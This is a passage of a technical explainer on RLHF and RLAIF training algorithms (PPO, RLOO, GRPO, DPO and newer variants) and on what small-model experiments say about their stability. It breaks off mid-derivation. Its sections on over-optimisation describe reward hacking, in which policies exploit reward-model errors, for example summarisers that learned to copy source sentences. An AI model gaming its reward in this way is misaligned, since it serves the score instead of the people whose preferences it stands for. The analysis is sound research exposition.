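# Reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback on current large and small language models: what carries over from small tasks, and whether a more stable method is needed

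## What do RLHF and RLAIF compute?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model toward answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to score any answer. The language model then generates answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure, but a language model does the comparing or scoring. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in tuning most large models.

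Some of the algorithms come from robot control and video games, and researchers first tested many of them on language models with small tasks, such as training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to write positive film reviews. It is unclear how far those results hold for current models, and whether current models need a more stable method. Both answers depend on what the algorithms compute and what "stable" means.

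### From comparisons to a score

The procedure starts from a model that already writes fluent text but may not stop once it has answered a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models of the same size continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been tuned, stops after a two-sentence answer.

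The first part of that work is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which engineers train the model on prompts paired with good answers. The model learns to predict each answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). But good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is no single correct answer. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better, so in the next stage they compare answers.

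*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the participant preferred GPT-4's answer. The dataset stores this as a triple of the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$.

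A reward model turns many such triples into a scoring function $r(x,y)$. In the usual design it is a pretrained language model whose last layer engineers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

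Training minimises $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ over the dataset. When the two scores are equal, the model gives the preferred answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. With a two-point lead, they are 88% and 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every score would not change it. A score of 3.1 therefore has no meaning on its own, which matters later when the optimiser multiplies by the score.

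### The objective, and who supplies the reward

The last stage tunes the policy, which is the field's name for the model in training, written $\pi$. The aim is a high average score without straying far from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

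The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over answers sampled from the policy. The constant $\beta$ sets its weight. For a single answer, the two terms combine into a shaped reward, $R = r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For example, if an answer scores 2.0 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to produce it, the logarithm of the ratio is about 3.0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.3 and the shaped reward is 1.7.

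The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. A policy that moves far from those answers will produce text that the reward model overrates. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) reports that optimising the score with no penalty makes the model's text less coherent.

RLAIF keeps this objective but gets the labels from a language model. This judge can compare pairs of answers to produce training data for an ordinary reward model, as in constitutional AI, where it follows a list of written principles. It can also score answers directly during training. Liu, Shi and Sun describe work that used GPT-4o to mark medical answers right or wrong. In both cases, the judge's preferences stand in for people's, so its biases become part of the training target.

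Verifiable rewards are a larger change because they involve no learned judge. A program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, or runs tests on a piece of code, and the reward is typically 1 or 0. These rewards have little noise, but correct answers may be rare, so the difficulty is in finding any to learn from rather than in estimating what people want. A learned judge can also give rewards of 1 or 0, as GPT-4o did when it marked medical answers.

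Using a rule-based checker can also change the objective. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that such a checker stays accurate however far the policy moves, so the KL term is unnecessary. They set $\beta$ to zero, which also saves the memory the reference model would occupy. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models do the same. Training on mathematics without the KL term optimizes a different objective from RLHF, even when the update rule is identical, so evidence about its stability may not fully carry over to RLHF.

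### The policy gradient

Choosing a token is a discrete step, so we can't differentiate the score through the text with respect to the model's weights. The policy gradient uses the derivatives of the token probabilities instead.

For one prompt, the expected reward is a sum over every answer the policy could write: $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,R(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Differentiating gives $\sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y|x)\,R(x,y)$. (The shaped reward also depends on $\theta$ through its KL charge, but that extra piece averages to zero.) Nobody can compute a sum over all possible answers. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over answers drawn from the policy:

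$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient of the expected reward by sampling. The program draws answers from the model, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update is also a sum over tokens.

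In its basic form, the estimate is noisy. If four answers have rewards of 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0, the update pushes up the first three, including the poor third answer, merely because their rewards are positive. Adding ten points to every reward leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, but all four answers then get nearly the same large push, and the useful information is in the small differences between them.

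Subtracting a well-chosen baseline $b$ from the reward greatly reduces the noise in the update. The average update stays the same as long as $b$ does not depend on the answer, since $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla\log\pi] = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y|x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than expected. Most of the algorithms below differ in how they estimate the advantage.

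### PPO: a clipped ratio and a value model

Sampling long answers from a large model is slow, so engineers would like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the samples come from an outdated policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated steps on the plain objective often cause "destructively large policy updates". Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is their answer. It uses the importance ratio

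$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

which is the token's probability now, divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. For each token PPO then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Take a token with an advantage of +1. Once its ratio has reached 1.3, the clipped value of 1.2 is the smaller of the two; it is a constant, so the token contributes no gradient. If the ratio has instead slipped to 0.7, the unclipped term is the smaller one and the gradient still pushes the probability up. The clip thus blocks further movement in a direction that has already gone far enough and leaves corrections alone. It is not a hard limit, since the gradients of other tokens can still carry this one past 1.2.

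The old policy in this ratio is the policy at the start of the current batch, whereas the reference model is the policy at the start of the whole run. The clip restrains how much the policy changes on each batch, and the KL penalty restrains its total change from the reference model.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each and policy networks of two 64-unit layers. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result, clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 and the best KL penalty scored 0.74. Without either, the score was −0.39, because on one task training left the robot far worse than random. This is good evidence for limiting policy updates when training small controllers from random weights. Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a fine-tuned model instead, and researchers disagree about how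 many of PPO's parts it needs.

On the first gradient step of each batch the ratio is exactly 1, so the clip has no effect. Lambert notes that many language-model runs take only one step per batch, in which case the clip never acts at all. The Tülu 3 team ran four PPO update iterations per batch for its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models and cut this to one for the 405-billion model to keep training stable. (In practice the ratio can start away from 1 when the sampling program and the training program compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.)

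PPO's baseline comes from a value model, a second large network that takes a partly written answer $s_t$ and predicts the reward still to come, $V(s_t)$. The prediction error at each token is $\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Generalized advantage estimation computes the advantage as a weighted sum of the current and later errors, $A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$. In RLHF the reward $r_t$ is only the KL penalty until the last token, where the reward model's score is added. With $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is the actual total reward from that point on minus the value model's prediction, which is noisy, but errors in the prediction do not bias the gradient. Setting $\lambda = 0$ reduces the noise by using the value model's next prediction in place of the actual later rewards, so errors in that prediction do bias the gradient.

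The value model is trained alongside the policy to minimize squared error. It can cause further problems and takes a lot of memory. According to Ahmadian and colleagues, PPO can need four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

### RLOO and GRPO: the group as baseline

If the program samples several answers to the same prompt, their average reward can serve as the baseline and the value model can go. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer with the mean of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to reduce PPO's memory use, subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. For a group of $G$ answers:

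$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Both methods give every token of an answer the same advantage. For the four answers from before, leaving the KL charge aside:

| Reward | Mean of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
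| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | −0.27 | −0.53 |
| 0.0 | 0.53 | −0.53 | −1.07 |

The group mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.374, so the top answer gets 0.6 / 0.374, or 1.60. This uses the population formula. PyTorch's default divides by $G-1$ inside the square root, which gives 1.39, so two programs that both implement "GRPO" can take steps of different sizes. The RLOO column is the deviation from the group mean times 4/3, a constant for groups of four. Leaving an answer out of its own baseline therefore changes little, and the main difference between the two columns is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

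That division changes the step size from prompt to prompt. If the four rewards shrink tenfold, to 0.10, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.00, the top RLOO advantage falls to 0.08, while GRPO's stays at 1.60. This protects GRPO when a reward model's scores are unusually large or small. It also makes GRPO take a full-sized step when four answers are about equally good and their scores differ by only hundredths of a point, perhaps by chance.

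The KL penalty strengthens this effect. RLOO subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the two keep their proportions. GRPO usually adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, which isn't divided by the spread of the group's rewards. A small spread therefore magnifies the reward term but leaves the penalty unchanged. With a learned reward, the penalty then restrains the policy least on the prompts where the scores are least informative.

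Dividing by the standard deviation has a different effect when a checker scores each answer 1 or 0. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the example of eight answers that split seven to one. The standard deviation is 0.33, so GRPO multiplies the deviations by 3.0, against 2.0 for an even split. The absolute advantages then add up to 5.3 for the seven-to-one group and 8 for the even one. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4. Dividing therefore narrows the lead of contested prompts but does not reverse it, so the example does not support the guide's conclusion that GRPO puts most weight on prompts that are almost decided and very little on contested ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) states the effect exactly: with large groups, GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, instead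 of $p$ itself. That function is steepest near 0 and 1.

Opinions differ on whether this is a fault. Liu, Chen and colleagues call it a bias, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) credits the division with keeping the gradient signal reliable when rewards are sparse, and Lambert points out that a hard prompt with one success in the group may be especially useful to learn from. One small trial suggests the choice matters little early in training. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on school arithmetic problems, with a checker providing the reward. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 on two seeds, and standard GRPO reached 0.526 on one. Dr. GRPO's average lead was smaller than the difference between its own two seeds.

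GRPO computes the advantage differently from PPO but keeps PPO's ratio and clip. Its original loss averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, so longer wrong answers receive a smaller penalty per token. With an advantage of −1, the penalty is 0.01 per token for a 100-token answer and 0.001 for a 1,000-token answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that part of the growth in answer length during training comes from this, not from better reasoning. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most software libraries now average over all the tokens in the group, so the name GRPO covers more than one loss.

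### DPO: the same objective without sampling

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same KL-penalised objective and reaches a loss that needs neither sampling nor a separate reward model. For a fixed reward function the objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down by its reward. The constant $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one, is a sum over all possible answers and out of reach. But rearranging gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel. With the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the policy:

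$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the policy and the reference agree, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket equals 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. The loss would be the same if training lowered the log-probability of the preferred answer by 3 and that of the rejected answer by 8. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so you cannot tell from the loss alone whether the preferred answer is becoming more likely.

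DPO has no importance ratio, clip or advantage, so it avoids several of the ways PPO can fail. But the policy learns only from answers already in the dataset, and DPO still relies on the assumption that a single score per answer explains people's choices.

### Three things called instability

Engineers use the word "unstable" for three different problems, and a fix for one may do nothing for another.

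The mildest is a noisy gradient. The policy gradient is averaged over a few sampled answers, so a different sample would give a different update. The noise grows when the reward is sparse, because most samples then score 0 and an occasional one scores 1. The gradient norm (the size of the update) fluctuates from batch to batch around a steady level, while held-out quality (performance on prompts or problems outside training) still slowly improves. Noise wastes computation but isn't necessarily harmful. Baselines, larger groups and larger batches reduce it.

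Collapse is a lasting fall in performance. The robot that ended up worse than random in the PPO paper's tests is a small example. During a collapse, the gradient norm may rise sharply and fail to settle, and the KL divergence may jump within a few steps because the policy has moved suddenly away from the reference model. Entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, may rise so high that the text turns to noise. It may also fall to nearly zero. The policy then writes the same answer every time, so all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages in RLOO and GRPO are zero, and learning stops without an obvious failure.

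Rising answer length is another warning sign. Answers that reach the length limit are cut off, and Lambert describes how a reward model then gives unpredictable scores to the fragments, which are unlike anything in its training data. But GRPO's averaging rule can also lengthen answers in an otherwise healthy run, so longer answers alone aren't enough to diagnose collapse. PPO-style programs usually also log the clip fraction, the share of tokens whose ratio lies outside the permitted range, as a measure of how strongly the limit is constraining the policy.

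The third problem is over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. This can happen even when the optimiser works correctly. Liu, Shi and Sun treat it as a consequence of maximising an estimate. A reward model may be accurate on average over the answers people compared, but training pushes the policy towards the highest scores, and among answers of equal quality, the one the reward model overrates most scores highest. As the policy moves towards such answers, it also moves outside the range where the preference data are informative. The resulting answers are often repetitive, long-winded or overdone in style. DPO may also be affected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) left open whether a slight late decline in its own results was due to over-optimisation.

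In an over-optimised run, the gradient norm can stay steady and the KL divergence can rise smoothly while the training reward looks excellent. The problem shows only in held-out quality, which for preference tuning must be assessed by people or by a judge not used in training. Larger groups and tighter clips do not correct the reward model's errors, and a more stable optimiser with the same reward model may simply reach those errors sooner.

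## What have small fine-tuning tasks shown?

Researchers first looked for noise, collapse and over-optimisation on tasks small enough to repeat, sometimes with a reward they knew exactly. In the early tests, GPT-2 or T5, a Google model of similar size, wrote a few words or sentences. In 2026 two teams proposed more stable forms of RLHF and tested them on models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

### Positive continuations and copied summaries

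In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a reward model, a KL penalty and PPO to fine-tune a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They trained it to read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and write the next 24 in a positive tone.

The first experiment in "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used no human labels. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews provided the true reward, and a simulated labeller always chose the continuation with the highest score. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, training on a learned reward model worked almost as well as training directly on the classifier's score. The learning curves come from a smaller version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, run with five random seeds.

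Because the team knew the reward, they could also estimate the best possible result by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the exact solution behind DPO. After two million training continuations, PPO was still well short of that optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap, so PPO was learning slowly rather than collapsing.

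Two runs with the same penalty weight $\beta$ but different seeds could end at quite different KL divergences from the reference model. For some experiments the team therefore used a controller that raises $\beta$ when the KL divergence is above a target and lowers it when it is below. If the target is 8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) and the measured value is 12, the controller caps the 50% excess at 20% and multiplies it by 0.1, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. The target for the version with human labels was 10 nats. At that divergence, a typical answer from the policy is about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

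In that version, 5,000 human choices were enough to train a model that labellers preferred to the untuned one in 88% of cases, and to a policy trained on the Amazon classifier in 77%. The classifier provided a known reward, which made the optimiser easy to check, but it matched these labellers' preferences poorly.

When trained with 60,000 labels to write summaries of up to 75 tokens, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The fault was in the labels, since PPO had trained the policy to produce summaries that labellers preferred. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were looking for copied text as a quick check on accuracy.

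The team considered variation between runs the largest source of variance, but could not estimate it because repeating runs with human labels was expensive. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 in only 40% of comparisons. A policy for descriptive writing did badly with 2,500 labels, which the team attributed to chance in the reinforcement learning. A modest difference between two single runs of this kind is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than the other.

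### RL4LMs, GRUE and NLPO

Three years later, *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) introduced RL4LMs, an open-source library for this kind of training, and GRUE, a set of seven writing tasks for comparing algorithms. The tasks include finishing a film review from the IMDb dataset, writing a sentence that uses given words, and summarising news. The review task used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and the others used T5-base with 220 million. Most rewards were automatic, with a sentiment classifier for the reviews and, for other tasks, formulas such as METEOR, which measures overlap with a reference text. The team averaged its results over several seeds.

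They suspected that PPO is unstable on text because the policy chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, far more actions than most reinforcement learning algorithms were built to handle. Their own algorithm, natural language policy optimization (NLPO), is PPO with a limit on which tokens the policy may sample. NLPO keeps a copy of the policy and refreshes it at fixed intervals. At each position, the policy may sample only from the tokens the copy rates most likely, with just enough tokens included for their probabilities to add up to 0.9.

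In the IMDb results, the untuned model scored 0.489 for sentiment, with a perplexity of 32.2. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under plain GPT-2, so lower values mean more natural text.

| Setting | PPO sentiment | PPO perplexity | NLPO sentiment | NLPO perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| After SFT | 0.626 | 35.0 | 0.620 | 34.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.858 | 41.4 |
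| No discount | 0.651 | 41.0 | 0.624 | 43.7 |

NLPO leads PPO in sentiment by 0.009, but after SFT, which most current pipelines include, PPO leads by 0.006. The case for NLPO is better across the whole benchmark, where human raters scored SFT with NLPO above SFT with PPO on all five tasks they rated. The same raters scored plain SFT above SFT with PPO on two of those tasks, although the automatic metrics favoured PPO on all five. Ramamurthy and colleagues interpret this as possible reward hacking that the metrics missed.

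The last row of the table concerns the discount factor, which the team considered important for stability. RL4LMs multiplies the final reward by 0.95 for each token between the choice being credited and the reward. Without this discount, perplexity rose about as much as it did without the KL penalty, but sentiment improved much less. The discount works only on short answers, because the first token receives about 31% of the final reward in a 24-token answer but less than $10^{-22}$ of it in a 1,000-token answer. Ziegler's team had trained GPT-2 without a discount.

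A finding about dropout is more useful for large models. Training loss often diverged with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. This is probably because a token's probability then differs between sampling and training, even when the weights are the same. In large pipelines, using separate programs for sampling and training can cause the same error.

The RL4LMs paper left REINFORCE out of its comparison on the grounds that PPO was already known to be strictly better. It cited the original PPO paper, which did not train language models. Ahmadian and colleagues later challenged the claim using models with 7 billion parameters.

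### Twenty-two runs on film reviews

*Direct Preference Optimization* also used the task of writing positive film reviews, with a known reward so that the team could score every policy exactly. Its 22 runs included PPO runs with target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and DPO runs with values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5. Every 100 steps, the team measured each policy's average true reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

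Errors in a reward model therefore can't explain PPO's lower scores, but tuning still might. Training continued until convergence, but Ziegler's comparison with the optimum showed how far short PPO can fall when it learns slowly. Each PPO or DPO setting was also run only once, so the test doesn't measure how much results vary between seeds. It provides evidence that DPO was more efficient on this task, but very little about stability.

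### Dividing one score among sentences

Ordinary RLHF gives a whole answer one score. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a structural cause of instability, because training pushes every token in a long answer in much the same direction whether or not it helped. Other methods divide the score among tokens, but the reward model is trained on people's choices between whole answers, so its score for a single token is mostly noise. S2T-RLHF divides the score among sentences first.

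To measure how much a sentence matters, the program deletes one word from it, scores the answer again, and records the change, repeating this up to three times per sentence. A regression then relates the changes in score to the changes in the sentence's embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and produces an influence vector for each sentence. A formula from bargaining theory turns these vectors into shares that add up to one. If the vectors are unrelated, each share is proportional to the vector's length, so lengths of 4, 1 and 1 give shares of two thirds, one sixth and one sixth.

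A small network next splits each sentence's share among its tokens, and PPO uses the result to adjust the advantage $A$ of the whole answer:

$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\big]$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. For example, a token with three times the average share gets an advantage of $1.5A$ if the clip's upper limit is 2 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The bracket is never negative, so the method can change the size of a token's advantage but can't reverse its sign. Training therefore still makes an irrelevant sentence in a good answer more likely, which is part of the problem that Chen and colleagues set out to fix.

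Chen and colleagues tested S2T-RLHF on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, training only a small set of added weights on a single GPU. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and a 2-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. Across three random seeds, the PPO objective changed by an average of 0.0113 per logged step in the first 1,000 steps of ordinary RLHF, and by 0.0010 with S2T-RLHF. Between steps 5,000 and 6,000, the averages were 0.0111 and 0.0072. The spread around these averages is larger than the difference between them. Late in training, S2T-RLHF had a higher KL divergence and more variable reward scores than ordinary RLHF, and they count both as signs of less stability.

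Ordinary PPO showed no sign of collapse at the standard settings. The reported collapse occurred at a higher learning rate, in two other methods that divide the score among tokens. These results suggest that S2T-RLHF is a safer way to divide a score, but they are weak evidence that ordinary PPO needs replacing.

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, S2T-RLHF won 53% of comparisons against ordinary PPO-based RLHF and lost 36.5%. The margins were wider with Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B as the policy. But S2T-RLHF's extra scoring raised the time per step from 11.7 to 21.2 seconds, and both methods were trained for the same number of steps. Ordinary RLHF could have taken about 1.8 times as many steps in the time S2T-RLHF used.

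### Merging the penalty and the clip

PPO's KL penalty and clip keep the policy near the starting model $\pi_0$ and near $\pi_t$, the policy that wrote the latest batch. As training moves $\pi_t$ away from $\pi_0$, fewer policies are close to both. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, replace the two restraints with a weighted pair of penalties:

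$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[A] - \beta\big(\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_t)\big)$$

This is equivalent to a single penalty toward a blended reference model, proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. If an answer has a probability of 1% under $\pi_0$ and 16% under $\pi_t$, the blend gives it 4% when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 12% when $\alpha$ is 0.1, before rescaling. With a small $\alpha$, the reference model moves with the policy during training.

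The objective has an exact solution, as in DPO, and the team turned it into an algorithm called dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR). The policy writes four answers to each prompt, and DAR fine-tunes it on them as if they were example answers, each with the weight

$$\min\!\left(\Big(\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\Big)^{\alpha} e^{A/\beta},\; 20\right)$$

The advantage $A$ is measured in standard deviations. The main tests used $\beta = 0.05$. Leaving the first factor aside, this means an answer only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap of 20, and one equally far below average gets a weight of 0.05. At these settings, DAR comes close to fine-tuning on the better-than-average answers and ignoring the rest. It never directly lowers an answer's probability, which may partly explain why it trains smoothly.

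In the main tests, Qwen2-7B learned from scores that the larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct gave its answers. Summaries were limited to 64 tokens and dialogue replies to 256. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's, over three seeds. DAR won 92.4% of comparisons on average, ahead of GRPO with 85.2%, RLOO with 83.5% and PPO with 78.8%. Most of its lead over GRPO came from the short summaries (98.3% against 83.0%), and the two were level on harmlessness. With Qwen2.5-7B and newer judges, DAR still led but RLOO moved ahead of GRPO, so the order of these two critic-free methods depended on the set-up.

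The team also tried a reward model trained on human preferences, starting from an instruction-tuned model and allowing answers of up to 1,000 tokens. DAR still came first by a small margin, scoring 8.54 on MT-Bench (a conversation test marked out of ten) against 8.43 for GRPO and 8.33 for the starting model.

He and colleagues optimised the same two penalties with a REINFORCE-style policy gradient to separate the effect of the objective from that of the training method. The reward collapsed, so the two penalties do not guarantee stability by themselves. However, this version used DAR's coefficients rather than ones tuned for it, and it took four gradient steps per batch with no importance ratio to correct for outdated samples.

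PPO with both penalties beat standard PPO in 58.5% of comparisons, but the penalties may not explain the whole difference, because it also used three times the learning rate and made one pass over each batch instead of four. DAR also looks better than its rivals on a plot of reward against KL divergence, but its KL values there are a weighted blend of the divergences from the starting model and from the previous policy. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a policy 20 nats from the starting model and 1 nat from the previous policy would appear at 2.9 nats. This does not affect the win rates.

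In another experiment, the team reversed the direction of the second KL term in PPO. The learning curves became steadier, but the final reward was lower because the policy had become too conservative.

### How these tests differ from a current pipeline

All the policies above are dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many current large models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The table lists this and the other main differences.

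| Difference | Tests above | Current large-model pipeline | Effect on a ranking of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 24 to 75 tokens for Ziegler and colleagues; limits of 64 to 1,000 for He and colleagues | Hundreds of tokens for chat, often thousands for reasoning | Could reverse it |
| Model size | 117 million to 9 billion parameters | Up to hundreds of billions or more | Mainly changes cost |
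| Architecture | Dense | Often mixture-of-experts | Could reverse it |
| Sampling program | Often shared with training | Usually separate and faster | Could reverse it if the probabilities disagree; otherwise changes cost |
| Stale samples | A few updates on each batch | Samples may come from several versions back | Could reverse it |
| Reward | Known classifier or formula in the early tests; learned model or AI judge in the later ones | Learned model, AI judge, checker or a mixture | Could reverse it |
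| Length of training | Two million short answers, or a few thousand small steps | Varies widely; long runs on large batches | Could reverse it if the learning curves cross |

Answer length can matter in DAR because the first factor in its weight is a ratio for the whole answer, calculated as a product over all its tokens. If the current policy makes each token 2% more likely than the starting model did, and $\alpha = 0.1$, the factor is 0.88 for a 64-token answer, 0.14 for 1,000 tokens and about $2\times10^{-9}$ for 10,000. In a batch of mixed lengths, short answers would dominate the update. Settings that work best on short summaries may therefore fail on long reasoning, and the team used different coefficients for its 1,000-token test.

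Model size mainly affects the resources a method needs. PPO's value model, for example, takes up more memory as the policy grows, which makes methods without a value model more attractive even if the results are equally good. But larger models also tend to start from a better policy, which can change how methods rank. On the sentiment task, for example, starting from an SFT policy put PPO ahead of NLPO.

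A token's probability can change between sampling and updating if the model is a mixture of experts, if sampling and training use separate programs, or if the samples are stale. PPO corrects for such changes, plain REINFORCE does not, and offline DPO doesn't need to. A test on a small dense model with fresh samples therefore can't show which method works best when the probabilities differ.

The source of the reward matters when comparing optimisers. A stronger optimiser always looks better if the reward is exact, but it may over-optimise a learned reward and produce answers that people judge to be worse than a weaker optimiser's.

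Learning curves crossed in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The version that divided the score only among sentences earned more reward than the token-only version in the early and middle stages, but the token-only version finished higher. A researcher relying on a short test would have picked the sentence-only version, unless fitted scaling curves could have predicted the crossing.

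## Does preference tuning need PPO, or reinforcement learning at all?

PPO was the usual optimiser in early RLHF, but its clip and value model come from work on robots and games, where training starts from random weights. In 2024 Ahmadian and colleagues argued that a pretrained language model doesn't have the problem these parts solve. An earlier method, DPO, does preference tuning without reinforcement learning.

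### The case against PPO's safeguards

A policy with random weights can take almost any action, so a single batch of samples can make it much worse. A fine-tuned language model has only a few plausible ways to continue a sentence. In Llama-7B after SFT, Ahmadian and colleagues found that after the first token of an answer, the most likely next token held about 60% of the probability at each step, and the top 16 held over 90%, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They concluded that gradients vary little from sample to sample, so the drawbacks of PPO's methods for reducing that variation outweigh the benefits.

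The measurement gives this conclusion only moderate support. Consider the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to the network's logits, the numbers it turns into token probabilities. Its average squared length is

$$1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

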